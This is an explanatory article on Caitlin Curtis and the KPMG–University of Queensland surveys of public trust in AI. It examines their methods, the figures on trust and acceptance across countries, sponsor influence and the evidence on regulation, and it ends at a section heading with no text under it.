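# Caitlin Curtis and the KPMG–University of Queensland surveys of public trust in AI

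## Who is Caitlin Curtis, and what are the surveys she co-wrote?

Caitlin Curtis is a researcher at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, Australia, who works on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and genetic technology. Between 2020 and 2023 she published three survey reports on public trust in AI with Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey, who both study trust in organisations and technology. The university issued the reports jointly with KPMG, an international accounting and advisory firm. The first covered Australia, the second five countries and the third seventeen. Gillespie and Lockey continued the series in 2025 with a survey of 47 countries, which Curtis did not co-write.

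### From genomics to trust in AI

Curtis started out in genomics, the study of an organism's whole DNA, and holds a doctorate from the University of South Florida. She later trained in policy and communication. According to an older University of Queensland page, *Dr Caitlin Curtis*, her research then widened to how science and new technology affect society, with a focus on trust in AI and genomic technologies.

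Curtis continued to work on genetics after she began studying trust in AI. Her current University of Queensland profile, *Dr Caitlin Curtis*, lists 56 works from 2007 to 2026. Those from 2021 include the five-country trust report, a computer security paper on analysing genomes held in several places while keeping the data private, and an article with James Hereward on police use of DNA to infer a person's appearance and ancestry. AI and genetic testing raise a similar difficulty for the public because both involve handing over personal data to a system people cannot inspect.

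Curtis was Research Fellow (Trust) at the time of the first survey. *Dr Caitlin Curtis*, a profile from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, lists her as Research Fellow and Lecturer, and credits her with leading the creation and teaching of a course, Responsible AI, in the university's Master of Business Analytics. It covers the ethical, legal and social issues of AI and automated systems, and the university counts it among the first of its kind in Australia. Curtis also moderates a public series, "Ask Me Anything about AI", in which technical experts and people from law, policy and social science answer audience questions.

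Much of her work is for readers outside universities. She has written more than a dozen articles, ten as lead author, for *The Conversation*, a news site where academics write for the public. The University of Queensland puts the articles' readership at over 500,000. She has held a media residency for scientists at the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, and won a Tall Poppy Science Award, which recognises research and science communication. She has also contributed to five formal submissions to national inquiries.

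When the series began, Gillespie was Professor of Management at the University of Queensland and held the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust. The surveys measure trust with a scale adapted from one she published in 2012. Lockey, who was a Research Fellow (Trust) like Curtis, is first author of the 2020 report, and Gillespie is first author of every report since. Curtis is listed third on all three reports she co-wrote. The credits don't specify what each university researcher contributed, so the findings can only be attributed to the team.

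### What the surveys mean by trust

In everyday speech, "trusting AI" can mean thinking it is accurate, being happy to use it, or just having no objection to it. The surveys ask about each of these separately.

In this research, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020) divides it into willingness to act on the system's output, such as a recommendation or decision (reliance), and willingness to share information with the system so that it can do its job. Respondents answered eight questions on a seven-step scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". The reports call people around the midpoint "ambivalent", whether they are undecided or have mixed feelings.

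Perceived trustworthiness is a belief about the system, which a respondent can hold without risking anything. In the 2020 survey, it had two components. Ability meant that the system's output is reliable and accurate. "Integrity and humanity" meant that developers built the system on sound ethical principles, that it is open about the data it collects, and that it respects users' rights.

Acceptance is broader still. The 2020 survey measured it with a single question, in which people chose the word that best fitted their view of AI: reject, tolerate, accept, approve or embrace.

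A driver may believe that her navigation app finds good routes, which is perceived trustworthiness. If she still refuses to let it record her location, or to follow it down an unlit road she does not know, her trust is low. She may nevertheless have no objection to other people using such apps, which is acceptance. The headlines "most people accept AI" and "most people do not trust AI" can therefore both be true of the same respondents.

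The data support the distinction between believing AI is trustworthy and being willing to trust it. In their survey *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of .79 between perceived trustworthiness and trust. The two are closely related, but more than a third of the variation in one is not accounted for by the other. People typically score AI higher on trustworthiness than on trust, and the team's explanation is that only trust exposes a person to risk.

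### The four surveys

The 2020 report was meant to supply local evidence for an Australian debate about trust in AI that had relied on speculation and surveys from other countries. Besides trust, the survey covered whom respondents wanted to develop and regulate AI, whether they thought existing safeguards were sufficient, which uses of AI at work they were comfortable with, and how well they understood the technology. The University of Queensland (2021) named Gillespie, Lockey and Curtis as the leaders of the follow-up, which added the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023) extended the series to every inhabited continent.

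| Report | Fieldwork | Countries | Respondents | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 June to 21 July 2020 | Australia | 2,575 | Lockey, Gillespie, Curtis |
| 2021 | 2020 | Australia, Canada, Germany, UK, US | 6,054 | Gillespie, Lockey, Curtis |
| 2023 | September and October 2022 | 17 | 17,193 | Gillespie, Lockey, Curtis, Pool, Akbari |
| 2025 | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 47 | 48,340 | Gillespie, Lockey, Ward, Macdade, Hassed |

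The 2023 report came out when ChatGPT was already famous, but its respondents had answered before OpenAI released the chatbot in late 2022. All three of Curtis's surveys therefore record opinion from a time when few people had knowingly held a conversation with an AI system. The 2025 study is the only one in the series conducted after ChatGPT's release, and the first to include questions about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request.

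The mix of countries also changed. None of the five countries in the 2021 report is an emerging economy. The 2023 report includes four (Brazil, India, China and South Africa, which it calls the BICS countries), and the 2025 study includes 17 among its 47 countries. People in emerging economies express more trust in AI, so the average over all respondents can rise from one report to the next even if nobody has changed their mind. For comparisons over time, the 2025 team used only the 17 countries in the 2022 survey and the questions and applications common to both rounds. Different people answered in each round, so the comparison can show a shift in a country's opinion but not in any individual's.

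### How the team found and questioned people

All the respondents came from online research panels, which are pools of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires, usually for a small reward. The panel company invites enough of them to fill a target for each group. In 2020 the researchers set targets by gender, age and state to match figures from the Australian Bureau of Statistics. In 2025 the panel company Dynata supplied between 1,001 and 1,098 people per country, and the team matched them to official statistics on gender, age and region.

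Matching makes a sample resemble the population on the traits it uses, but not necessarily on others, such as education or ease with computers, which plausibly affect what a person thinks of AI. Some of the national samples have gaps of this kind, which the next section covers. Lockey and colleagues ran one relevant extra check. They asked whether respondents had downloaded COVIDSafe, the Australian government's contact-tracing app, and compared the share with that in a national survey by the Australian National University. The two figures were 43% and 44%, so the panel looked much like the rest of the country on one real decision about giving data to a piece of software.

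The questionnaires defined AI for respondents. The 2020 report describes it as computer systems that do things that usually require human intelligence. By 2025 the team had switched to a simplified form of the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and showed it to respondents only after asking how well they understood AI.

Opinions about "AI" in the abstract may say little about opinions of a particular product, and the surveys deal with this by random allocation. In 2020 a computer assigned each person either to AI in general or to one of four use cases:

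- healthcare AI, which helps doctors diagnose and treat patients
- human resources AI, which helps managers decide on hiring and promotion
- policing AI, which predicts the likely places and perpetrators of crime
- investment AI, which recommends shares to trade

Each respondent read a short description of one system and answered the trust questions about that system alone. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the groups should be alike in every other way, so a difference between the answers on healthcare and those on hiring can be attributed to the application. The 2025 study kept healthcare, human resources and AI in general, and used generative AI as its fourth option. The drawback of this design is smaller groups, since splitting about a thousand people in a country among four options leaves only around 250 for each.

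Gillespie and colleagues also tested the 2025 questionnaire on two pilot samples of more than 700 people each. They had separate translators put it into other languages and back into English, and they excluded respondents who rushed or failed attention checks.

### KPMG's part in the research

The reports credit the University of Queensland with the scientific work. KPMG also says, on its page about the 2023 study, that the university's team led it and that KPMG Australia "worked with" the university on the survey. Five KPMG staff acted as advisers in 2020, and the advisers on the 2023 report included Alison Kitchen, the chairman of KPMG Australia.

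KPMG also paid for part of the research. The 2023 study received funding from the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust grant and an Australian Government grant to the University of Queensland's AI Collaboratory, according to the university's project page, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The 2025 study drew on a research partnership between KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne, with further money from KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne.

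KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises organisations on adopting and governing AI. The 2025 report lists a Global Head of Artificial Intelligence and a "Global Trusted AI Transformation Leader" among the firm's contacts. A finding that the public is wary of AI, and that organisations can win people over through better governance, is good for that business. The 2020 report recommends independent ethics reviews, codes of conduct and AI ethics certification, which may be sound advice but are also services an advisory firm can charge for.

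University control over design and analysis protects against the cruder forms of sponsor influence, such as slanted questions or buried results. The 2020 report prints the wording of many questions beside the answers, so readers can judge whether the questions are leading. It also includes findings that a business sponsor is unlikely to have wanted, such as that Australians trusted commercial organisations least to develop AI.

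The arrangement offers less protection against subtler influence. Advisers can affect which topics a survey covers and which recommendations its report makes without changing the figures. A research group whose senior post bears the sponsor's name also has reason to want the partnership to continue. The roles of adviser and author sometimes overlapped, too. Ali Akbari, who advised on the 2020 report while he was KPMG Australia's Artificial Intelligence Capability Lead, is the fifth author of the 2023 report, though it does not list him among its four University of Queensland researchers. None of this is evidence that the figures are wrong, but it is a reason to give the percentages more weight than the accompanying advice, and to compare both with surveys that KPMG did not fund.

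### Curtis and the 2025 study

By 2025 the survey series had moved to the University of Melbourne with its leaders, Gillespie and Lockey. Gillespie now holds the Chair of Trust at the university's Melbourne Business School, where Lockey is a Senior Research Fellow. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, the university's announcement of the results, names them as leaders of the study. Curtis stayed at the University of Queensland and is not listed in the 2025 report's research team, advisory group or acknowledgements.

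The study nonetheless builds on her earlier work. Gillespie and colleagues describe it as the fourth in a single research programme. They measured trust with a seven-item scale they had "validated in our prior surveys", and measured changes in opinion against the 2022 data from the report Curtis co-wrote. They cite that report by name as the origin of their driver model, a statistical model that estimates how strongly different beliefs predict trust.

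In 2026 Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey also published an article with three other researchers in the *Information Systems Journal* on how public services can demonstrate that their use of AI is trustworthy.

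## How many people trust AI, and how firm are the figures?

None of the surveys found a majority of respondents willing to trust AI. The lowest share was 28%, in five Western countries in 2020, and the highest was 46%, in 47 countries in the winter of 2024–25. The percentages depend heavily on which answers the researchers count as trust, which application they ask about, and which countries they include.

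| Fieldwork | Where | Asked about | Willing to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Australia | AI in general | 31% |
| 2020 | Australia, Canada, Germany, UK, US | AI in general | 28% |
| 2022 | The same five countries | AI in general | 36% |
| 2022 | 17 countries | All use cases together | 39% |
| 2024–25 | 47 countries | All use cases together | 46% |

### From eight answers to one label

The researchers score trust by averaging each person's eight answers on a scale from 1 ("completely unwilling") through 4 ("neither willing nor unwilling") to 7 ("completely willing"). Under the cut-offs in the 2023 report, an average below 3.5 counts as unwilling, 3.5 to 4.5 as ambivalent, and above 4.5 as willing.

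Suppose a respondent answers 5, "somewhat willing", to four questions and 4 to the other four. Her mean is 4.5, so she counts as ambivalent, although she leaned towards trust four times and never away from it. If she changed one 4 to a 5, her mean would rise to 4.625 and she would count as willing. A man who answers 6 to half the questions and 2 to the other half has a mean of 4 and also counts as ambivalent, though he may hold firm views. He may, for example, be happy to rely on what AI tells him but determined not to give it his data.

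This middle group is large. Among Australians who answered questions about AI in general in 2020, Lockey and colleagues classed 39% as unwilling to trust it, 30% as ambivalent and 31% as willing. The average answer was slightly on the unwilling side of neutral.

Press releases have tended to group people who are ambivalent about trusting AI with those who are unwilling to trust it. The University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) opens with the finding that 72% of people don't trust AI, but that figure includes everyone except the 28% who were willing to. The 2023 headline that 61% of people are "wary" of trusting AI likewise counts everyone except the 39% who were willing. "Wary" is a fairer word for a group that includes the undecided, and Gillespie and colleagues used it again in 2025 for the 54% who were not willing. But the University of Melbourne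 announced the same result as "more than half of people globally are unwilling to trust AI", which counts the undecided as unwilling. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, reports the result more accurately as 46% being willing to trust AI.

In 2020, 31% of Australians were willing to trust AI, 39% were unwilling, and 30% were in the middle. It is correct to report either that 69% do not trust AI or that 61% are not unwilling to trust it, but both figures include the middle 30% without showing it separately.

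The 2021 press release also describes Australians as "leading the pack" in distrust. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 report, where the Australian trust figure of 31% is slightly above the five-country average. A three-point difference is small enough to be due to chance anyway.

### Many people accept AI without trusting it

Acceptance is much more common than trust, and its measured level depends even more on the cut-off. Lockey and colleagues found that in 2020, 7% of Australians chose "reject", 28% "tolerate", 42% "accept", 16% "approve" and 7% "embrace". Acceptance is therefore 65% if it includes everyone from "accept" upwards, but 23% if it includes only those who chose "approve" or "embrace".

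The 2023 survey replaced that single choice with a three-item scale, on which 55% of Australians accepted AI. Because the measure changed, the drop from 65% to 55% can't show whether Australians changed their minds. In 2025 Gillespie and colleagues put acceptance at 72% across 47 countries, but they also found that most people's acceptance or approval was low or moderate. The 72% is better read as the share who do not object to AI than as the share who are keen on it.

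The 2020 survey had a separate question on support for developing and using AI. According to the report's text, 57% of Australians support AI in general, 26% are neutral and 28% oppose it, which adds up to 111%. The opposition figure is a mistake, and the chart shows 17%. The 28% is for specific applications, such as AI in hiring, which drew more opposition than AI in general.

### Trust depends on the use and on what people must hand over

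In the 2023 report, respondents across the 17 countries were more willing to trust AI in healthcare (44%) than in human resources (34%). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since thousands of people answered about each. The questionnaires describe both systems as tools that inform a professional's decision, so the gap doesn't come from only one of them replacing human judgement.

The Australian answers from 2020 show a similar split. Lockey and colleagues found that 49% supported the use of AI in healthcare and 34% in human resources. In healthcare, 42% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, while the same share thought the risks outweighed the benefits in human resources.

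Australians were also more willing to trust AI in general than the specific applications (31% compared with 27%), and fewer were unwilling to trust it (39% compared with 46%). Respondents asked about the specific applications were less likely to agree that these produce reliable and accurate output (44%, compared with 56% for AI in general), but more likely to agree that these operate with integrity and humanity (42%, compared with 33%). The team attributes this to people judging AI in general by stereotype, while a described system gives them something tangible to assess. If so, a poll that asks only about "AI" partly measures a stereotype of AI as capable but unprincipled.

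In 2020, 45% of Australians were unwilling to share information with an AI system, and 40% were unwilling to rely on its output. People were more reluctant to share information than to rely on output both for AI in general and for the specific applications. Averaging the two kinds of question therefore understates trust in a system that requires no information from its user and overstates it in one that requires a medical history.

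### The gap between countries

In the 2023 report, the share of people willing to trust AI ranged from 75% in India and 67% in China to 16% in Finland. The table gives figures for eight countries from Gillespie and colleagues' summaries of the same data.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Accept AI | Think benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 95% | 81% |
| Brazil | 56% | 87% | 71% |
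| Germany | 35% | 76% | 42% |
| Australia | 34% | 55% | 44% |
| Canada | 32% | 56% | 42% |
| France | 31% | 65% | 40% |
| Estonia | 26% | 73% | 42% |
| Finland | 16% | 63% | 44% |

Even a perfectly random sample of about a thousand people has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way, so the survey cannot rank Germany, Australia, Canada and France on trust, because their figures differ only slightly. The summaries still rank countries with similar figures. The Australian page places Canada below Australia on acceptance, although Canada's figure is higher (56% compared with 55%).

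The gap between Finland and China is far too large to be due to chance. Finland's results also suggest that low trust does not necessarily reflect ignorance or fear. Finns were half as likely as Australians to be willing to trust AI, but just as likely to think its benefits outweigh its risks. Fewer than two in five Finns felt fearful or worried about AI, and 57% said they understood it, a higher share than in other Western countries.

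The 2025 study again found higher trust in emerging economies, where 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Gillespie attributed the gap to the "greater relative benefits and opportunities" that AI offers people in emerging economies and to the technology's growing role in economic development. According to the University of Melbourne, 82% of people in emerging economies reported benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies. This is consistent with her explanation but does not prove it, because people who already trust AI may use it more and give it more credit.

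The division of countries into advanced and emerging economies is also rough. Gillespie and colleagues name Norway, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia as advanced economies with comparatively high trust and adoption. Hungary and Romania count as emerging economies but have much lower AI use than most other emerging economies.

### Could the samples have produced the gap?

Some of the national samples in 2022 were far from representative. In India, 89% of respondents had a university degree, though only a small minority of adults there do. In Israel, people over 55 made up 8% of the sample but should have made up 31% based on population figures.

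The Israeli survey's gap in older respondents probably matters less than it seems. In Australia in 2020, 36% of people aged 18 to 39 were willing to trust AI, compared with 24% of those aged 40 to 55 and 23% of those over 55. If age made the same difference in Israel, including the missing older people would lower the Israeli figure by about three points at most.

The surplus of graduates in India's sample could matter more. A degree made no substantial difference to trust among Australians in 2020, but across the 47 countries in the 2025 study, graduates were more trusting than others. If a tenth of Indian adults are graduates, and Indians without degrees are 20 points less willing to trust AI than those with them, the national figure would be about 59% rather than 75%. India would still be far above Finland, but the reported 75% would be much too high.

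The team reports that the gap between the BICS countries and the rest remains after controlling for age and education. In effect, the analysis compares people of similar age and schooling across countries, such as Indian and Finnish graduates in their thirties. Gillespie and colleagues report the same for emerging and advanced economies in 2025. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the whole gap comes from young, educated respondents.

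However, controls cannot make up for the missing answers of people outside the sample. If the Indian sample was about average in size, it included only about 110 people without a degree, all of whom had joined an online survey panel. They may have little in common with a farm worker who has never been online. In the 2025 data, 92% of respondents in both India and Nigeria said they used AI tools at least every few months, which suggests how selective the panels can be. A large share of adults in both countries is not online, so the figure can describe only those who are.

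Controlling for age and education also does not remove differences in how people answer questionnaires. In some cultures, respondents agree more readily or choose stronger words, which would raise their trust scores because the trust questions all measure willingness. The questions on emotions allow a partial check, because someone who says yes to everything should report more worry as well as more optimism. In 2022, 82% of Brazilian and 95% of Chinese respondents felt optimistic about AI, compared with 51% of Australians, but similar shares felt worried in all three countries (47% in Brazil, 45% in China and 47% in Australia). A tendency to say yes would not by itself produce that pattern.

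### Has trust gone up or down?

Trust in AI in general rose from 28% to 36% between 2020 and 2022 in Australia, Canada, Germany, the UK and the US. The two years used separate samples, but even if only a fifth of each sample answered questions about AI in general, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points, so the rise is probably real, at least among people who join survey panels. ChatGPT cannot have caused it, because it came out after the 2022 fieldwork.

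The increase from 39% in the 2023 report to 46% in the 2025 study does not reflect a further rise in trust. The 2025 study has a larger share of emerging economies. If its averages of 57% for emerging economies and 39% for advanced ones applied to the earlier mix of countries, the overall figure would be about 43%. The study also asked about a different set of AI applications, four instead of five, and covered a different set of advanced economies, some with unusually high trust, which also affects the average.

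Gillespie and colleagues found that in most of the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, people came to see AI as less trustworthy and became less willing to rely on it. Employees' trust in AI at work fell in some of these countries. More people felt worried, and fewer thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The change was sharp in Brazil, where the share who were worried rose from half to 75% and the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71% to 44%.

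AI use grew quickly over the same two years. The share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71% across the 17 countries, and the share who used it themselves at work rose from 54% to 67%. Gillespie and colleagues think the two trends are connected. They think people who try generative AI discover its limitations, such as its tendency to produce false statements that sound confident, and become more careful about relying on it.

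That is plausible, but some of their other results fit it poorly. People's ratings of their own understanding of AI did not change overall, and neither did their ability to recognise it in everyday products. In 2022, 44% did not know that social media platforms use AI, compared with 46% in 2024. People also tend to trust AI more in countries where they use it more. First-hand experience of errors could still lower trust without making anyone feel better informed, but so could two years of alarming news about AI. Each round questioned different people, so researchers cannot use the surveys to separate these two explanations by checking whether people who took up AI after 2022 lost more trust than those who did not.

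## Do people want AI regulated, and would regulation make them trust it?

Most respondents in every survey in the series wanted AI regulated, and most did not think existing safeguards were sufficient. The researchers found that the belief that safeguards are sufficient predicts trust in AI more strongly than any other belief in their models, and concluded that stronger regulation would raise trust. The surveys are good evidence that people want regulation but much weaker evidence that it would raise trust.

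### Why the share fell from 96% to 70%

| Report | Share wanting regulation | Whom the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, Australia | 96% | Everyone who did not tick "regulation is not needed" |
| 2021, five countries | 81% | Probably a broad group as well |
| 2023, 17 countries | 71% | People who disagreed that regulation is not needed |
| 2025, 47 countries | 70% | People who said regulation is needed |

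The first drop in the figures is due in large part to how the researchers asked the question, so the figures are weak evidence of a steady fall in demand for regulation. In 2020 Lockey and colleagues asked Australians to complete the sentence "AI should be regulated by" by ticking as many options as they liked from a list. Only 4% ticked "regulation is not needed". The 96% is everyone else, including people who ticked an option without feeling strongly about it and people who ticked only "industry", which means letting companies regulate themselves.

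Respondents to the 2023 survey used a scale to rate their agreement with the statement that regulation is not needed, and 71% is the share who disagreed. People with no firm view could choose the midpoint, which kept them out of that figure. If, out of 100 people, 71 wanted regulation, 4 opposed it and 25 didn't mind either way, the tick-list could give a figure of 96% by including those 25, while the scale could give 71%.

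The 81% in the 2021 report probably comes from a broader count, like the Australian 96%, and should not be used as a midpoint in a trend. The 2023 report gives 2020 figures of only 66% for the UK and 57% for the US. If the five countries had equal weight, Australia, Canada and Germany would have had to average 94% to bring the overall figure up to 81%. That is unlikely if everyone answered the same question and the team counted the answers in the same way.

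The last two figures also don't show that opinion held steady, because the 2025 study covers 30 more countries. Most people wanted regulation in all of these surveys, including in the US in 2020, where the figure was lowest at 57%.

### What people want managed, and by whom

Part of the demand for regulation comes from uncertainty. In 2020, 81% of Australians agreed with statements such as "There are many unknowns about AI". Most also expected harms such as fake online content (70%), surveillance (69%), data privacy breaches (69%) and cyber attacks (67%) to affect many Australians within ten years, but only 35% expected autonomous weapons to do so.

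Lockey and colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to "carefully manage" each of twelve such problems. At least 90% of respondents rated each one very or extremely important. These ratings are weak evidence of people's priorities, since few people would say that cyber attacks or biased courts need no careful management. The answers about likelihood are more informative because they vary by problem.

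Australians wanted several regulators at once. The government was the most popular choice (66%), followed by co-regulation between government and industry (60%), existing regulators (59%) and industry (42%). These figures add up to 227%, so respondents chose more than two options on average. Many of those who chose industry may therefore have wanted industry rules alongside official oversight, rather than self-regulation alone.

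In another pair of questions, respondents said how much confidence they had in various institutions to develop and use AI, and to regulate and govern it, "in the best interests of the public".

| Institution | High or complete confidence to develop and use AI | High or complete confidence to regulate and govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Australian universities and research institutions | 55% | 45% |
| Defence forces; security and defence agencies | 51% | 46% |
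| Technology companies | 34% | 25% |
| Federal government | 28% | 32% |
| State government | 27% | 28% |
| Other commercial organisations | 24% | 19% |

Twice as many Australians wanted the government to regulate AI as had high confidence in the federal government to do it well. These answers are compatible, since people can want regulation and still doubt the government's ability to provide it. Another 36% had moderate confidence in the federal government, and 30% had little or none. The share with little or no confidence was 43% for technology companies and 45% for other commercial organisations.

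The team concluded that Australians generally have less confidence in institutions to regulate AI than to develop it. This was true of universities and companies, but respondents had slightly more confidence in the federal government to regulate AI than to develop it. They had more confidence in technology companies than in the federal government to develop AI, but less to regulate it. Respondents seem to have judged technical skill separately from suitability to supervise.

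Suspicion of motives may explain some of this. Most Australians (76%) thought commercial organisations innovate with AI for financial gain, and only 35% thought they do so for the benefit of society. But 67% also attributed financial motives to government. A little over 40% of people under 40 had high confidence in technology companies to develop and use AI, compared with fewer than 30% of older respondents.

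Universities may have scored high partly because a university ran the survey and respondents who knew this were being polite. The defence result is hard to turn into policy, since defence agencies do not normally supervise hiring software or medical devices. It may reflect what people think of the armed forces in general more than their views on AI.

Pew Research Center's *More people trust their own country and the EU to regulate AI* reports that people around the world trust the US and China less than their own country or the EU to regulate AI. A person can therefore favour government regulation but object to relying on the rules of the country where an AI company is based.

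### Do people think the current safeguards are sufficient?

In 2020, 25% to 32% of Australians agreed with each of five statements that current safeguards are adequate, while 43% to 47% disagreed. They were most sceptical that existing rules are "sufficient to control AI". In the 2023 report, 39% of respondents across 17 countries thought safeguards were sufficient, compared with 43% across 47 countries in the 2025 report. As with trust, these averages cover different mixes of countries.

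Respondents may have known little about the laws they were rating. Only 51% of Australians in 2020 had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year, and 61% reported a low understanding of it. Yet more than 90% gave an opinion on each of the five statements about safeguards. Many must have answered from a general impression of government, business or technology rather than by comparing the law with the risks. These opinions may still affect how people behave, but they are poor evidence about the quality of the law.

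### How the driver models work

To find out which beliefs go with trust, the team built one driver model for the 2020 survey and another for the 2023 report. The 2020 model used path analysis, which estimates several connected equations together. One equation predicts trust from beliefs about safeguards, jobs and so on, and another predicts acceptance of AI from trust and some of the same beliefs. The 2023 model used structural equation modelling, which extends path analysis by treating answers to several questions as imperfect measures of one underlying attitude and allowing for the error in each.

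Both models produce standardised coefficients. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. A coefficient of .50 means that if two people differ by one standard deviation in their belief in safeguards, and are alike on the other beliefs in the model, the model predicts that their trust will differ by half a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, that is the distance from the average to a point above about 69% of people. A negative coefficient means that stronger belief goes with less trust.

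| 2020 driver (Australia) | Coefficient | 2023 driver (17 countries) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current safeguards are sufficient | .50 | Institutions: safeguards are sufficient, and government and companies inspire confidence | .50 |
| The impact of AI is uncertain | −.20 | AI has benefits | .37 |
| AI will create more jobs than it eliminates | .17 | AI has risks | −.14 |
| Familiarity with AI | .13 | Knowledge of AI | .12 |

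A coefficient of .50 describes how trust differs between people with different beliefs about safeguards. It does not mean that safeguards account for half of trust, or that half of all people would trust AI if the law were better. It also depends on which other beliefs are in the model, because some of the predictive power attributed to one belief may come from a related belief that the researchers left out.

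In the 2020 model, trust predicted acceptance with a coefficient of .44. Lockey and colleagues found that belief in safeguards was linked to acceptance only through trust, so the indirect link is the coefficient between safeguards and trust (.50) multiplied by .44, or .22. Uncertainty, jobs and familiarity also had direct links to acceptance. Age made a small difference to acceptance (.06), and a university education made no significant difference to trust or acceptance.

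The matching .50s at the top of the two columns are for drivers that only partly overlap, so the 2023 result isn't a straightforward replication of the 2020 one. The 2023 driver combines the beliefs about rules and laws that made up the 2020 driver with confidence in government and companies to develop, use and govern AI. Someone who thinks companies will use AI in the public interest is close to saying that AI will be used well, regardless of the law. The 2023 coefficient therefore can't be attributed to regulation alone.

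The outcome in the 2020 model also combines willingness to rely on AI, which is how the team defines trust, with how trustworthy people think AI is. The model therefore cannot show whether belief in safeguards makes people more willing to rely on AI or simply accompanies a better opinion of it.

In the 2023 model, people's scores on the drivers explained 84% of the variance in their trust scores, which is very high for a study of attitudes. The team may have identified nearly everything that matters, but a model can also reach such a figure when its predictors and its outcome partly measure the same attitude.

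### Does belief in safeguards cause trust?

Lockey and colleagues describe stronger regulation as a "clear pathway" to more trust. For this to work, new laws would have to persuade people that the safeguards are sufficient, and that belief would then have to make them more willing to trust AI. The driver models cover only the second step, and they cannot prove or disprove it.

Respondents answered all the questions in a single questionnaire, so the data do not show which attitude came first. People may trust AI because they believe the law protects them, or people who already like AI may assume that it is under control. The arrows in a path model represent the researchers' theory about what causes what, and a model with an arrow reversed can often fit the same answers equally well.

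General confidence in institutions and new technology could also produce both belief in safeguards and trust in AI, because people who have it would tend to answer favourably about AI laws and AI systems alike. If this confidence had a correlation of .7 with each, it would create a correlation of .49 between them (.7 × .7), even if neither affected the other. The 2020 model adjusts for three other beliefs about AI, but not for general confidence in institutions.

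The wording of the questions adds to the problem, because at least two of the five safeguards statements combine a feeling about AI with a judgement about the law. One is about whether there are enough safeguards to make the respondent feel "comfortable with the use of AI". Another reads "The current law helps me feel that the use of AI is safe". A lawyer who thinks the rules are excellent but would never want AI used on her medical records might disagree with the first statement, while an enthusiast who has never thought about the rules could easily agree. Some of the link between safeguards and trust therefore comes from how the questions are worded.

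A tendency to agree with survey statements is a less convincing explanation. It would also make people who agree that AI has many unknowns appear more trusting, but in the 2020 model they appeared less trusting.

Comparisons between countries raise doubts about whether regulation leads people to believe that safeguards are sufficient. In the 2023 report, people in India and China were the most likely to think safeguards sufficient and the most willing to trust AI, although Gillespie and colleagues note that these countries rank low on AI governance. This fits the idea that belief in safeguards goes with trust, but suggests that the belief need not depend on how good the safeguards are. However, governance rankings may miss things that residents care about, such as whether the authorities act quickly when something goes wrong.

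The pattern might instead reflect national income. The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* describes Ipsos polling in which the public in every country with a GDP per person below $36,000, adjusted for local prices, expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. The public was most cautious in richer countries, except Singapore. People who expect AI to improve their lives may view both the technology and its regulators more favourably. Political systems may matter too. Across the 47 countries surveyed in 2024–25, trust in AI tends to be lower where democracy is stronger, even after allowing for differences in demographics and AI literacy. Citizens of democracies may be more used to hearing criticism of their government's rules.

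### The case for the team's interpretation

The team has a reasonable theory that belief in safeguards comes before trust because it gives people a reason to trust. Most people cannot inspect an AI system, just as airline passengers cannot inspect an engine, so they rely on rules, inspectors and the prospect of compensation to make the risk acceptable. If they have no such protection, or don't believe in it, refusing to rely on the system is sensible.

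The 2023 model also gives the theory some support, even though its main driver changed. The 2020 model did not include perceived benefits, so its result for safeguards could have come from general enthusiasm about AI. The 2023 model included them, and the institutional driver was still the strongest. The result also held across a much larger and more varied set of countries, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one Australian sample. However, repeating the same kind of survey cannot correct a problem that all such surveys share.

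Even if the whole .50 were causal, the gain in trust would be moderate. If a new law raised everyone's belief in safeguards by half a standard deviation, a large change for a single law, the model would predict a rise in trust of a quarter of a standard deviation. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the share of Australians willing to trust AI in general would rise from 31% to about 40%, with most still unwilling or ambivalent.

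An experiment could test the causal claim more directly. The team already assigned use cases at random, and researchers could do the same with safeguards. Half of the respondents could read about a hiring system that the law requires an independent body to audit, and the other half about the same system without that requirement. Even a clear difference in trust between the groups would not show whether people notice real laws, which they learn about through news reports and experience, if at all.

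The team has pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI, as a real-world test. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, a few weeks after the fieldwork for the 2025 study ended, so that study can serve as a baseline but cannot show what effect the rules have once they apply.

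A later survey could compare how trust changed in EU countries such as Finland, France and Germany with how it changed in countries outside the EU, such as Australia and Canada. The comparison is needed because trust was already falling in most of the 17 countries before the prohibitions applied. If trust fell everywhere but less in the EU, the law might have helped. If it fell equally, the law might have made no difference, or too few people might have heard of it. Asking respondents whether they knew about the law would help distinguish these two explanations.

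## What do Curtis and her colleagues say governments and organisations should do?

Curtis and her colleagues want stronger AI laws, but they also place much of the responsibility on organisations that use AI systems, whether or not they built them. Laws take years to pass and take effect, while a hospital, bank or employer can start checking its own systems now. The evidence that such checks win people's trust is modest, and the team's most detailed success story comes from a government agency that built its own system.

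### The "perfect storm" argument

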